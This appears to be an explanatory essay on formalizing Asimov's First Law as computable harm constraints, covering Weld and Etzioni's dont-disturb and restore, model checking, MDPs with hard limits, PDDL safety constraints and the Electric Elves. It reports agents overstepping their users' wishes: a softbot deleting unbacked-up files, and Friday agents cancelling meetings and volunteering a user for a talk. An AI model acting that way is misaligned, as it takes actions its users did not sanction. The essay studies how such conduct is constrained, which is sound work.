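# Formalizing Asimov's First Law: "do not harm" as a constraint in AI planning and verification

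## The First Law and the tools for making it computable

In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, the First Law of Robotics is built into the deepest layer of every robot's design. His short story *Runaround* (1942) states it as "a robot may not injure a human being, or, through inaction ...". A Second Law requires robots to obey human orders unless an order conflicts with the First, and a Third Law requires them to protect themselves unless that conflicts with the other two. Since 1994, some AI researchers have tried to replace the First Law's wording with a condition that a program can compute and, in some cases, that a proof can check.

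As written, the three laws are a strict ranking, but the mechanism Powell describes is looser. Each law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, and the potentials push against each other. In the story, a robot called Speedy is casually ordered to fetch selenium from a dangerous spot. Speedy was expensive, so its makers strengthened its Third Law. The order and the Third Law balance, and Speedy runs in circles around the selenium pool. According to the plot summary on Fandom, Powell breaks the deadlock by walking into the lethal heat, which triggers the First Law and makes Speedy rescue him. Both strict rankings and adjustable weights reappear in the technical work.

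The two halves of the First Law require different computations. The first half concerns only what the robot itself does, and a robot that never moves will usually satisfy it. The second half, the inaction clause, concerns harm from any source, so the robot has to predict what other people and the physical world are about to do, and then work out whether it could change the result. Dropping the second half leaves a loophole. In Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot", some robots have only the first half, and a character points out that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it could still catch the weight, and then not catch it.

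### Four questions from 1994

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, asked what it would take to make real agents obey the rule. (An agent here is any program or robot that chooses its own actions.) One of their examples is a "softbot", or software robot, with an order to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. The softbot did exactly what the user asked, which is the trouble. Weld and Etzioni wanted "some credible and computationally tractable means" of preventing this sort of thing, and they posed four questions:

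1. How should one formalize the notion of harm?
2. How can an agent avoid harmful actions without an impractical amount of computation?
3. How should an agent settle a conflict between its goals and the need to avoid harm?
4. When should an agent stop people from harming themselves?

The fourth question is narrower than the inaction clause. It covers someone about to delete all their own files, but not someone standing under a loose roof tile.

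A computer cannot apply the First Law as written, because "injure", "allow" and "harm" have no definition that a program could use. Gordon (2011), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, first published in 2000, calls the law too general to implement directly and proposes replacing it with specific, testable properties, such as "Never delete a user's file." All the approaches in some form replace the law with a harm constraint, a formal condition that the agent's plan or behaviour must satisfy. No proof about such a constraint can establish whether it captures much of what Asimov's law means.

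### States, actions and goals

Weld and Etzioni worked within classical planning, where the task is to find a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting point to a goal. Suppose a computer has a full disk and holds one file, a paper. The *state* is the list of facts that hold at a given moment. Here, the paper exists, the disk is full, and there is no copy of the paper on tape. An *action* has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can carry it out, and effects, the facts it changes. Deleting the paper requires that the paper exists, and its effects are that the paper is gone and the disk has space. Copying the paper to tape changes only whether there is a copy on tape.

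The *goal* is a condition on the final state, here that the disk has space. The plans "delete" and "copy, then delete" both reach it, but the goal doesn't favour the longer plan, so a planner that looks for the shortest one will lose the paper.

Some actions have a *conditional effect*, which occurs only if a stated condition holds when the agent acts. For example, emptying the trash folder destroys the paper only if the paper is in the folder. A planner that must avoid damage therefore has to track whether the condition holds.

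Classical planning makes the strong assumptions that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that every action has deterministic effects, and that only the agent changes the world. Under the last assumption, an agent that does nothing allows no new harm, so the First Law's inaction clause forbids almost nothing. This is one reason a formalization can seem to give a decent account of "do not injure" but offer very little on "do not allow".

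### Plans that never end, and statements about time

A classical plan stops when it reaches the goal. Many machines have no such stopping point, so Gordon gives them finite-state plans. A finite-state plan is a finite set of states joined by labelled arrows, which the agent can follow indefinitely. Her example has three machines on another planet. A far rover collects samples, a ferry rover carries them to a lander, and the lander transmits data to Earth. The far rover's plan has two states, "collecting" and "delivering", and the label on each arrow gives the combination of actions that makes the rover follow it. For example, if the far rover collects while the ferry rover is delivering, the far rover stays in its collecting state.

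Specifying what such a plan must or must not do requires a language that can describe whole stretches of time. Temporal logic adds the operators $\Box$ ("always") and $\Diamond$ ("eventually") to ordinary logic. If $p$ stands for "the lander is transmitting", then $\Box p$ means the lander transmits at every step, and $\Diamond p$ means it transmits at some step, now or later. A plan satisfies a formula if the formula is true of every sequence of actions the plan permits.

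Gordon concentrates on two kinds of formula. An *invariance property*, $\Box \neg p$, states that $p$ never happens. In the rover example, the ferry rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting:

$$\Box \neg(\text{ferry delivers} \land \text{lander transmits})$$

A *response property*, $\Box(p \rightarrow \Diamond q)$, states that whenever the trigger $p$ occurs, the response $q$ follows sooner or later. If the far rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive:

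$$\Box(\text{far rover delivers} \rightarrow \Diamond\, \text{lander receives})$$

The first half of the First Law, read as "the robot never injures a human", has the form of an invariance property. The second half, read as "whenever a human is in danger, the robot eventually helps", has the form of a response property. The second translation is loose because "eventually" means after some finite time, with no deadline. A robot that pulls a drowning swimmer out of the water too late to save them still satisfies the formula.

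A single bad step refutes an invariance property. Refuting a response property takes an infinite run in which the response never comes, because after any finite stretch of behaviour it still might. In a finite-state plan, such a run must keep returning to some of the same states, so a program can search for a loop in which the response never comes.

### Model checking

Model checking is an automatic search through all the reachable states of a finite model to decide whether a property holds. To check that the ferry rover never delivers during a transmission, the program starts at each permitted starting state, follows every reachable arrow, and looks for the forbidden pair of actions. The property holds if the pair never turns up. Otherwise, the program returns a counterexample, a sequence of actions that leads to the violation.

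Gordon's three machines have two, two and three states, which makes at most 12 combinations. She still doubts that most readers could tell from the diagrams whether the two properties hold. Her model checker found that both do. She also mentions that a model checker uncovered an error in a system meant to make buildings more resistant to earthquakes, and that the error would have made the vibrations worse.

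The main difficulty is the number of states. Machines acting together can have a joint state for every combination of their separate states, so ten machines with three states each have up to 59,049 joint states, and twenty have up to about 3.5 billion. Some techniques can greatly reduce the search (Gordon cites a system with $10^{120}$ states), but many apply only to certain systems, and few are fully automatic.

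A model checker's "yes" applies only to the model someone has given it. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, argue that no model of the real world will ever be exact, so one should verify the agent's choices, given its beliefs, and leave the outcomes to other methods. They work with BDI agents, programs that compute their decisions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Their tool runs through the possible executions of the agent's actual program, so nobody has to build a separate abstract model of that program. In one example, they prove that whenever a search robot in a disaster area believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. The robot might still leave behind someone buried under rubble whom its sensors missed. On their view, the robot has made no faulty decision, because it did the best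 it could with the information it had. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it is much weaker than a guarantee that nobody comes to harm.

### Uncertainty and reward

Real actions sometimes fail. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011), a survey first published in 1999, describes an office robot that fetches coffee and mail. When the robot tries to move to the next location, it might succeed 90% of the time and stay where it is the other 10%. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each possible next state given the present state and action, and a reward that measures how good the states and actions are. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything from the past that is relevant to predicting the next state. The solution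 is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state, and the best policy has the highest expected reward.

Suppose that delivering coffee earns 10 points and each attempt to move loses 1. From the next room the robot needs on average $1/0.9 \approx 1.1$ attempts, so setting off is worth about 8.9 points, compared with 0 for staying put. Now add a shortcut that saves 3 points' worth of movement but has a 1% chance of knocking somebody over, which the designer has scored at −100. The expected loss is 1 point and the saving is 3, so the robot takes the shortcut. With a penalty of −10,000 it would not. This is Speedy's problem again, because harm is one weight among others and whether the robot avoids it depends on the size of the numbers.

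Classical planning is the special case of an MDP in which every effect is certain and only reaching the goal counts. MDPs also allow events that the agent did not cause, such as mail arriving or the lab getting untidier in the office example. An MDP can therefore describe a danger that develops while the robot stands idle, which a classical planning problem cannot. Size is again a drawback. The six features of the office example (the robot's location, the tidiness of the lab, and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee) already give 400 states, and every further yes-or-no fact doubles the number.

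### Building a constraint in, or proving it afterwards

One place to put a harm constraint is in the planner. Weld and Etzioni's planner tests each new action against the constraint before adding it to the plan. If the planner works as they describe, every plan it produces obeys the constraint, including plans for goals its programmers didn't anticipate. Similarly, in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) change the algorithm that computes the best policy for an MDP so that the policy obeys the constraints, and they prove that the changed algorithm is correct.

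Verification starts with a finished plan or program, whether written by a human engineer or found by automatic search. A model checker tests whether it obeys the constraint, and a pass applies only to the plan tested. A plan that fails needs repair, and a plan that changes generally needs another check, although Gordon shows that certain changes can never break certain properties.

One could also require the agent to prove, before each action, that the action is harmless. Weld and Etzioni considered this, using a general temporal logic, and found it elegant but intractable. Another option is to block forbidden actions at run time, but Gordon objects that nobody then knows whether the rest of the plan is any good. With any of these approaches, the guarantee is only as good as the description of the actions. If the description of "delete" omits that the file disappears, neither a careful planner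 nor a model checker will detect the loss.

### Where the approaches part

Weld and Etzioni treat harm as a change to the world that their planner must either never make (*dont-disturb*) or undo by the end of the plan (*restore*). Pynadath and Tambe set hard limits on an agent that otherwise maximises expected reward. Gordon lets agents learn, but wants every property proved before learning to hold afterwards. Some roboticists address the inaction clause directly, with robots that simulate the result of each possible next action and step in when a person is heading for danger. Others, following Fisher and colleagues, use model checking to prove that a robot chooses ethically given what it believes.

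Definitions of harm differ in their baseline, the situation an outcome is compared with to decide whether it is a harm. If a robot gives a drug that slows a patient's decline, the patient ends up worse off than before the robot acted but better off than without the drug. Weld and Etzioni use the state of the world at the time of the command as their baseline. This works well for files on a disk, but it would count the patient's outcome as a harm even though the drug helped.

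The approaches also differ in where the description of harm comes from. Weld and Etzioni have people give the agent a list of protected conditions, and they expect different users to have different notions of harm. Gordon also leaves the properties to the user. For a pilotless aircraft, Fisher and colleagues took three rules from the official Rules of the Air, including the rule that two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right.

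## Harm as a forbidden change: Weld and Etzioni's planner

One way to keep an agent from doing damage is to give it a utility function, which ranks the possible states of the world from better to worse. Weld and Etzioni decided against this because the planner would then have to find the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every plan, instead of stopping at the first one that works. Their agent accepts any plan that reaches the goal and breaks no constraint. They concede that their constraints can express less than a utility function can, but the constraints are easier to fit into an ordinary planner.

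The logical alternatives were too slow. They included proofs in temporal logic and planners that accepted goals about stretches of time, one of which Weld had helped to write. Reactive agents, which respond directly to what they sense without planning, would have required too much engineering. Somebody would have to work out safe behaviour separately for every goal the agent might have, then repeat the work for each user with a different notion of harm.

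Weld and Etzioni kept the planner and limited the kinds of harm users could describe to it. They loosely compare this to older work on knowledge representation, where researchers made inference tractable by restricting what the language could express.

### The definition of *dont-disturb*

A *dont-disturb* constraint contains a single logical sentence, $C$. This is their main example:

$$\textit{dont-disturb}\big(\text{written.to.tape}(f) \lor \text{isa}(f, \text{file})\big)$$

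The variable $f$ can stand for anything, so this constraint applies to each file separately. Each file must either have a copy on tape or still exist on the disk (written $\text{isa}(f, \text{file})$). The softbot may therefore delete a file only if it has a copy on tape.

For the formal definition, let $W_0$ be the description of the world at the start, $A_1, \dots, A_n$ the actions in order, and $W_j$ the description of the world after action $A_j$. A substitution $\theta$ puts a particular object in place of the variable, so $C\theta$ is the constraint as it applies to that object. The plan satisfies *dont-disturb*$(C)$ if, for every step $j$ from 1 to $n$ and every substitution $\theta$,

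$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta$$

where $\models$ means "entails". If the planner has left the order of some actions open, every permitted order has to pass.

Because of the condition on $W_0$, *dont-disturb* forbids only new violations. Suppose the constraint is that all of user Gore's files are read-protected, and one of them is already readable when the command arrives. The agent doesn't have to protect that file, but it must not make any of the others readable.

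Weld and Etzioni had a technical reason for this. Earlier "behavioral constraints" required the agent to make $C$ true over some period. Anyone who writes several such constraints has to check that they can all be true together, and no algorithm can decide this in general for sentences of first-order logic. Constraints written with *dont-disturb* don't need this check, because the empty plan satisfies any set of them. An agent that does nothing changes nothing, and so creates no violations. This is a fairly weak kind of consistency, since it doesn't guarantee that the agent can reach any particular goal within its constraints.

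Weld and Etzioni's example of this contains a small error. They write that *dont-disturb*$(P(x) \land \neg P(x))$ is perfectly legal and forbids the agent to change whether $P$ is true of anything. But no consistent description of the world entails a contradiction, so the "if" part of the definition is never true and the constraint forbids nothing. Forbidding those changes requires two constraints, *dont-disturb*$(P(x))$ and *dont-disturb*$(\neg P(x))$.

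The formal definition also differs from the informal one that comes before it, on which a plan satisfies the constraint if "none of the actions make C false". Suppose the softbot creates a temporary file, scratch.tmp, and deletes it when it has finished. The informal definition forbids the deletion, because the constraint was true of scratch.tmp while the file existed and deleting it makes the constraint false. The formal definition allows the deletion, because scratch.tmp did not exist at the start and had no copy on tape, so $W_0$ does not entail the constraint for that file.

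I think most users would want the formal version, since otherwise the softbot would have to archive all its own scratch files. But it has to delete them before the next command, because that command starts from a new $W_0$, in which any remaining scratch files have the same protection as everything else.

### Cleaning the disk

The softbot receives the order to reduce disk use. It builds its plan by refinement, gradually adding actions and constraints, as Weld (1994) describes in *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning*. The planner picks a subgoal, adds an action that achieves it, and then works on whatever that action needs. UCPOP is one such planner. In *UCPOP*, Penberthy and Weld proved that it is sound (every plan it returns works) and complete (it can find a plan if one exists). Such planners already check new actions for threats, effects that would undo something another action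 relies on. Weld and Etzioni extended this check to harm.

Before the planner adds an action, it runs a function called *violation*, which compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and returns the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. If an effect makes $P$ false and the constraint is $P \lor Q$, the constraint breaks only if $Q$ is also false, so the function returns $\neg Q$. It returns "true" if the effect is certain to break the constraint and "false" if there is no conflict.

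Suppose the planner is considering "rm paper.tex", the Unix command that deletes the file paper.tex. Its effect is $\neg\text{isa}(\text{paper.tex}, \text{file})$. That takes away one of the two ways for the constraint to be true, so everything depends on the tape:

$$\textit{violation} = \neg\text{written.to.tape}(\text{paper.tex})$$

Nobody has backed up the paper, so the deletion is a threat. The planner now has four possible repairs: disavow, confront, evade and refuse.

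The planner can disavow a threat, which means ignoring it, if the effect was already true at the start. It can therefore delete scratch.tmp, which didn't exist when the command arrived. It can't disavow the threat of deleting paper.tex, because that file did exist then.

The planner can confront a threat if the harmful effect is conditional. If the plan emptied the trash folder, for example, the planner could add a subgoal that the paper be somewhere else at that moment. It can't do this with the rm command, whose effect has no such condition.

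Evading means letting the effect happen while ensuring that the constraint stays true. The paper must be on tape after the deletion, so the planner works backwards to what must be true before it, a step known as goal regression. Deleting a file doesn't change the tape, so the paper must be on tape before the deletion. The planner makes this a new subgoal and adds an action that archives the paper, producing the longer plan "copy, then delete".

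If there is no tape drive, the planner has to drop the deletion, backtrack and look for another way to free space, perhaps by deleting a file that does have a copy. If every way of freeing space breaks a constraint, the agent should not carry out the order.

The protection is literal. If the softbot overwrites paper.tex with an empty file, it frees about as much space as deleting the file would, and the paper is lost either way, but $\text{isa}(\text{paper.tex}, \text{file})$ is still true. A user who anticipated this could add a constraint on the contents of files.

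### Wiping the tape

As stated, Weld and Etzioni's test for disavowing a threat is too permissive. Suppose the order is to free disk space and leave the tape blank. The planner archives the paper, deletes it from the disk, and then considers wiping the tape. The threatening effect is that the paper is not on tape. This was already true at the start, before the softbot made the copy, so the planner disavows the threat and wipes the tape, and the paper is gone from both places. Evading the earlier threat doesn't prevent this, because it only required the copy to exist when the paper was deleted from the disk. The formal definition forbids this plan, because the constraint was true of paper.tex in $W_0$.

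To fix this, the planner only needs to check whether the constraint as a whole was false of that file at the start, rather than whether the effect was true. The result for scratch.tmp stays the same, but the new test blocks the wipe of the paper. Weld and Etzioni use this test in their algorithm for *restore*, so the problem looks like an oversight rather than a flaw in the whole approach. They do not prove that the four repairs are enough to keep every plan safe, and trying to prove it would probably have revealed the problem.

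### What the checks cost

Each call to *violation* takes $O(ec)$ time, where $e$ is the number of basic facts in the action's effects and $c$ is the number of basic statements in the constraint once it is in a standard logical form. For one effect and the two-part tape constraint, that is about two comparisons. Most of the repairs are also fast. Refusing takes constant time, disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial state, and confronting takes time proportional to the size of the effect's condition. Evading takes as long as the goal regression.

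Weld and Etzioni made one compromise to keep the check fast. When the planner has decided to delete a file but hasn't yet chosen which one, *violation* may return a condition stricter than necessary. The planner stays safe but may overlook some acceptable plans. They believe a version without this defect would take exponential time in the worst case.

The total search time is much harder to predict. Each refusal leaves the planner with fewer options, which may speed up the search. But it may also remove all the short plans, so that the planner has to search much deeper for a safe one, or never stops. Confronting and evading also add subgoals. Weld and Etzioni's claim that an agent can detect potential harm in polynomial time therefore covers only detection, not the search for a plan that avoids the harm. They report no controlled experiments, which could have shown how the constraints affect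 search on typical problems. They offer definitions, algorithms and analysis, which they present as an illustration of the technical issues and not as the right way to formalize Asimov's law.

### Cleaning up afterwards: *restore*

*Dont-disturb* is often too strict. To print a compressed file, the softbot has to uncompress it first, and *dont-disturb*$(\text{compressed}(f))$ would forbid that even if the softbot compressed the file again straight afterwards. For such cases there is a weaker constraint, *restore*, which also suits chores like hanging up phones and closing drawers. A plan satisfies *restore*$(C)$ with respect to a goal $G$ if, for every substitution $\theta$,

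$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } \big(W_n \models C\theta \text{ or } G \models \neg C\theta\big)$$

Only the final state, $W_n$, has to meet the condition. The last part makes an exception for orders that require the change. If the user tells the softbot to uncompress a file, the softbot need not compress it again.

The planner works in two phases. In the first, it ignores tidiness and finds a plan that reaches the goal without breaking any *dont-disturb* constraint. In the second, it uses *violation* to check that plan for messes. If an action uncompresses a file, the planner adds "this file is compressed" as a new goal only if the file was compressed at the start. If one action affects a group of files, the planner adds a goal for each file that was compressed at the start. It then extends the plan to meet the new goals. If it runs out of ways to meet one, it drops that goal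 and moves on to the next.

Cleaning can also make messes. Wiping a countertop may drop crumbs on a clean floor, so the planner has to check the clean-up actions too. It can then plan to sweep the floor afterwards or catch the crumbs as they fall.

Planning in two phases can leave an avoidable mess. Suppose that either of two safe actions, $A_x$ and $A_y$, would achieve the goal, but $A_x$ makes a mess that cannot be cleaned up and $A_y$ makes none. Tidiness plays no part in phase one, so the planner may choose $A_x$, and phase two cannot undo the mess. For example, a user might want a phone number from a compressed mail archive. The softbot could search the archive as it is, or it could unpack it with no means of packing it again, and nothing in phase one favors the search. The planner could return to phase one whenever phase two fails, but it might end up trying every possible way of reaching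 the goal.

Weld and Etzioni report that this never happened in the cases they investigated, although they don't say how many there were. They have two explanations. One is that most actions are reversible, partly because people have arranged it that way, with undo commands on computers and dishwashers in kitchens. The other is a conjecture that most clean-up goals are "trivially serializable" with respect to each other, meaning that the planner can take them in any order and never has to undo one to achieve the next. (The main goal still has to come first, since compressing a file before printing it achieves nothing.)

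If both explanations hold, the extra work is proportional to the number of clean-up goals, which Weld and Etzioni equate with the length of the original plan. Equating the two requires a further assumption, because a single action, such as unpacking a folder of 1,000 files, can create 1,000 clean-up goals. If a clean-up goal is impossible to achieve, the planner might never halt.

### Which rule gives way

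*Dont-disturb* constraints override the user's goal, as in Asimov's laws. The goal overrides *restore* constraints, which reflects a judgement that users care more about getting their orders carried out than about tidiness.

The definition of *restore* is narrower than that judgement. Suppose the softbot can uncompress a file but has no command to compress it again, and the user wants the file printed. Weld and Etzioni want the softbot to uncompress and print it anyway, and their algorithm does this by abandoning the clean-up goal. But the goal "the file is printed" doesn't entail that the file is uncompressed, so the plan fails the definition of *restore* and the agent doesn't count as tidy in their sense. The ranking also gives an agent that can't clean up everything no way to decide which mess matters most.

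A strict ranking also rules out trade-offs. If the only way to stop a full disk from crashing a hospital's booking system is to delete one worthless file that nobody has backed up, the softbot must refuse to delete it. Weld and Etzioni list trade-offs among their open questions, and ask whether an agent could handle them without computationally demanding decision-theoretic methods.

Some ordinary rules fit neither constraint. For example, a robot might be allowed to unlock a medicine cabinet but never to leave it unlocked, whatever anyone orders. *Dont-disturb* would stop the robot from ever unlocking the cabinet, and *restore* would let it leave the cabinet unlocked if ordered to.

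### When the assumptions fail

All of this relies on the assumptions of classical planning. Weld and Etzioni say the most important open question is how to weaken two of them: that the world is static and that the planner has complete information. Both assumptions matter a lot for what *dont-disturb* protects.

The planner assumes that the agent is the sole cause of change. Under that assumption, any file that appears after the command must be the agent's own, so the rule that lets the softbot delete its scratch files is harmless. On a shared computer, the same rule can destroy the user's new work. Suppose the user orders the softbot to free disk space and five minutes later saves a new file, thesis.tex. Because the file wasn't there at the start, $W_0$ does not entail the constraint for it, and the softbot may delete it.

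Incomplete knowledge causes a different problem, because *dont-disturb* protects only conditions that the agent's description of the world entails. If the agent hasn't checked whether a user's diary is read-protected, the constraint doesn't apply to the diary, and the agent may make it readable. The rule could instead protect every condition that the agent doesn't know to be violated already. But then the agent would have to establish after each action that the diary is still protected, which it can't do without looking, so every plan with even one action would fail.

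When an action's effects are uncertain, there is no single $W_j$ in which to test the constraint. If the tape drive fails one time in a hundred, then after "archive" there are two possible worlds, and in one of them the paper has no copy. If the constraint must hold in every possible world, the softbot can never rely on having archived the paper to justify deleting it. Allowing the exception requires deciding how large a risk is acceptable, but the definition contains no probabilities with which to express that limit.

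To keep reasoning simple, Weld and Etzioni also ban general rules about how one fact follows from another, so each action's description has to list everything the action changes, including indirect effects. If deleting a settings file stops the payroll program from working, a constraint that protects the program prevents this only if the description of deletion lists that effect. They call this requirement unpalatable but standard in planning.

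### Broken eggs

Some goals use things up, and the question is how much. Weld and Etzioni's example is that "To make an omelet, you have to break some eggs". A *dont-disturb* constraint on whole eggs forbids omelets. With a *restore* constraint, the planner looks for a way to make each broken egg whole again, fails, and stops trying, so a plan that breaks twelve eggs is as acceptable as one that breaks three.

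Weld and Etzioni regard squandering resources as clearly a harm, and suggest a further constraint, *min-consume*, which would mark a resource as valuable and require the agent to use as little of it as possible. But to find the plan that uses the least, the agent may have to examine every plan that reaches the goal. They rejected utility functions because of the same need for exhaustive search, and they leave the problem open.

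### From *dont-disturb* to "always"

In 1998 a committee that included Weld published PDDL, a common language for planning problems, so that different planners could compete on the same tasks. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) included "safety constraints" and reused the tape example. As with *dont-disturb*, an agent had to avoid new violations but did not have to fix existing ones. Unlike *dont-disturb*, a safety constraint could be broken during a plan as long as it was true again at the end.

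The medicine cabinet needs this rule because the goal can't override it. The rule would also let a softbot make everybody's files readable for an hour and then protect them again. If the agent really is the only thing that acts, nobody can read the files during that hour.

*PDDL papers*, a history of the language from ICAPS, the main planning conference, records that the 2000 competition used a smaller version of PDDL. This version left out many of the features that had gone unused, including safety constraints, and later versions built on it.

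Constraints on how a plan reaches its goal returned in PDDL3. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, added "trajectory constraints", which apply to the whole sequence of states that a plan passes through. They note that some of these could serve as safety conditions, such as legal requirements that every valid plan must respect even though nothing physical enforces them. The closest to *dont-disturb* is "always". If a plan passes through the states $S_0, S_1, \dots, S_n$, then

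$$(\text{always } \varphi) \text{ holds if and only if } S_i \models \varphi \text{ for every } i \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } n$$

| Constraint | When it must be true | If it is already false at the start | If it conflicts with the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *dont-disturb* | After every action | The agent may leave it false | The agent refuses the order |
| *restore* | At the end | The agent may leave it false | The goal wins |
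| PDDL safety constraint (1998) | At the end | The agent may leave it false | No plan is valid |
| PDDL3 "always" | In every state, including the first | No plan is valid | No plan is valid |

An "always" constraint must also hold in the starting state, $S_0$. If one of Gore's files is readable when the command arrives, then "always, all of Gore's files are read-protected" is already false, and no plan can satisfy it, not even the empty one. So these constraints, unlike *dont-disturb* constraints, can be impossible to satisfy, and whoever writes them has to make sure they are true in the starting state.

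*Dont-disturb* is awkward to write in PDDL3. In ordinary temporal logic it is $\varphi \rightarrow \Box\varphi$, which means that if $\varphi$ is true now, it stays true. But Gerevini and Long interpreted any condition without a temporal operator as a statement about the end of the plan, so that goals from older versions of PDDL would keep their meaning. In PDDL3 the same formula therefore means that if $\varphi$ is true at the end, it was true throughout. A plan that deletes the only copy of the paper satisfies this formula because $\varphi$ is false at the end.

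When the starting state is known, there are two workarounds. The first is to list every file for which the constraint is true at the start and write a separate "always" constraint for each. This is equivalent to *dont-disturb*, but someone has to write a new list for every command. The second is to give those files a "protected" label in the starting state, which no action can change, and write a single constraint that every protected file is always on disk or on tape. The labels still have to be updated for every command.

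In other respects PDDL3 can express much more. Its "always-within" operator states that whenever one condition is true, another must become true within a set time, a deadline that an ordinary response property lacks. PDDL3 also has soft constraints, which a plan may break for a penalty. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) gives an example with three preferences, which carry penalties of 10, 5 and 1. A plan that breaks the first and third scores 11, and one that breaks the second and third scores 6, so the second plan is preferred. The score can also include a resource such as fuel, so a designer can write something like *min-consume*. The planner is then looking for the best plan again, which can require extra search.

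Small differences in how a preference is worded can change a plan's score. Under a single preference that no file ever disappears, a plan gets the same penalty for losing one file or a thousand, whereas a separate preference for each file makes the penalty grow with the number lost.

PDDL3 constraints describe states, but some prohibitions are more naturally about actions, such as Weld and Etzioni's example of an agent that must never handle a gun. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* (Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala, 2023) adds constraints on the actions in a plan, using PDDL3's temporal operators.

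Researchers still use "always" for hard safety rules. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) train language models to write robot plans, and give the example of a rule that no block may ever be on top of a fragile block. If a block is already there when the robot starts, every plan breaks the rule, even one that lifts the block off. Under *dont-disturb*, the robot could remove the block or leave it there.

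## Harm as a hard limit on an agent that maximises reward

Weld and Etzioni avoided utility functions because finding the best plan can take too long. A utility function is harder to avoid when actions have uncertain results, because the agent has to compare likely small gains with unlikely large losses, usually by calculating expected reward. The agent can be allowed to maximise expected reward within limits that it may not break for any amount of reward. *Human–AI Safety* (2024) describes this as a division between people's values, which the agent can trade off in its objective, and their needs, which become hard constraints.

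### A penalty compared with a limit

Suppose a hospital robot carries blood samples to a laboratory. It can wait for a crowded corridor to clear, or drive through the crowd. Each batch earns 10 points if the robot waits and 15 if it drives through, because the results arrive sooner. Driving through has a 1 in 1,000 chance of knocking a patient over. The designer set the penalty for that at 10,000 points, so the expected penalty for driving through is 10 points per trip.

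| Batches on board | Wait | Drive through | Choice with the penalty | Choice with a hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 − 10 = 5 | Wait | Wait |
| 4 | 40 | 60 − 10 = 50 | Drive through | Wait |

The load has changed, but the danger to the patients is the same. In general, a penalty $L$ for a harm with probability $p$ deters the agent only while $pL$ is greater than the extra reward. If the penalty were raised to a million points, the robot would wait with up to 200 batches on board but would still drive through with more. A hard limit requiring zero probability of knocking anyone over rules out driving through with any load.

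The limit applies even when there is a good reason to hurry. If the samples come from someone who is bleeding to death, waiting may do more harm than driving through, but the limit covers only collisions.

### The Electric Elves

Pynadath and Tambe developed their version of the hard limit for the Electric Elves, a set of software assistants used by their research group at the University of Southern California. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) gives a fuller account. Each member of the group had an agent named Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a talk, and order lunch. Friday often had to choose between acting alone and asking its user. Asking interrupted the user, and if the user didn't answer, colleagues could be left waiting in the meeting room.

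The first version learned rules from users' past choices and acted on its own if the user didn't answer within five minutes. It cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director, and later the group's weekly research meeting. It volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. One Friday agent delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

The group replaced the learned rules with a Markov decision process, whose rewards included the value of the meeting and penalties for keeping colleagues waiting, rescheduling, and interrupting the user. None of the four failures happened again. A wrong cancellation now carried a large penalty, so Friday asked before cancelling. The group added hard constraints only later, after users wanted more control over Friday's actions, so the improvement came from the better reward function.

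Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes by itself. The agents also chose the speaker for five of seven research presentations. Scerri and colleagues report only small mistakes, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. But the deployment had no control group, and several users had built the system. Some users started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and moved the meeting. Others felt they had less privacy because Friday posted their location on a web page.

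The reward function already contained one hard limit. A third delay to the same meeting normally carried a very large penalty, and a fourth carried an infinite one. When Scerri et al. increased the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, the computed policy started to include third delays, but no increase could make it include a fourth.

### Four kinds of constraint

*Revisiting Asimov's First Law* introduced four types of constraint, which users could set by filling in a form. They let people tell Friday things its designers didn't know, without having to write a reward function. Each one sets a probability to exactly 0 or exactly 1:

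| Constraint | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | The probability of ever reaching the state is 0 | A meeting never moves to noon |
| Forbidden action | The probability of ever taking the action in that state is 0 | Just before a meeting, Friday never acts without asking |
| Required state | The probability of eventually reaching the state is 1 | The meeting ends up with a confirmed time |
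| Required action | The probability of eventually taking the action in that state is 1 | Friday tells the other attendees about a delay |

The first two examples are based on constraints from the Electric Elves, and the last two are only illustrations. None of them has much to do with injury. Harm here is whatever a user chooses to forbid, as in Weld and Etzioni's planner.

### How the algorithm enforces them

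The standard way to solve an MDP is value iteration. It first sets each state's value to its immediate reward. It then repeatedly updates each value to the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, assuming the agent takes the best available action, until the values barely change.

The modified algorithm stores three things for each state, $\langle F, N, U \rangle$, instead of a single number. For a given action, it computes them as follows:

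- $F$ is true if the state or action breaks a forbidding constraint, or if $F$ is true of any state that could come next.
- $N$ is the set of requirements that the state or action meets, plus those that every possible next state meets.
- $U$ is the ordinary expected reward.

The agent compares actions by criteria that are strictly ranked, as Asimov's laws are. An action with $F$ false always ranks above one with $F$ true. If two actions have the same $F$, the one that meets more requirements ranks higher. Expected reward decides only between actions that are still tied.

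Because $F$ depends on later states, forbidding an action can also rule out earlier actions that might make it unavoidable. Suppose the corridor is so narrow that the robot can't stop or turn round once inside. If driving through a crowd is forbidden and a crowd might form, then entering the corridor is forbidden too.

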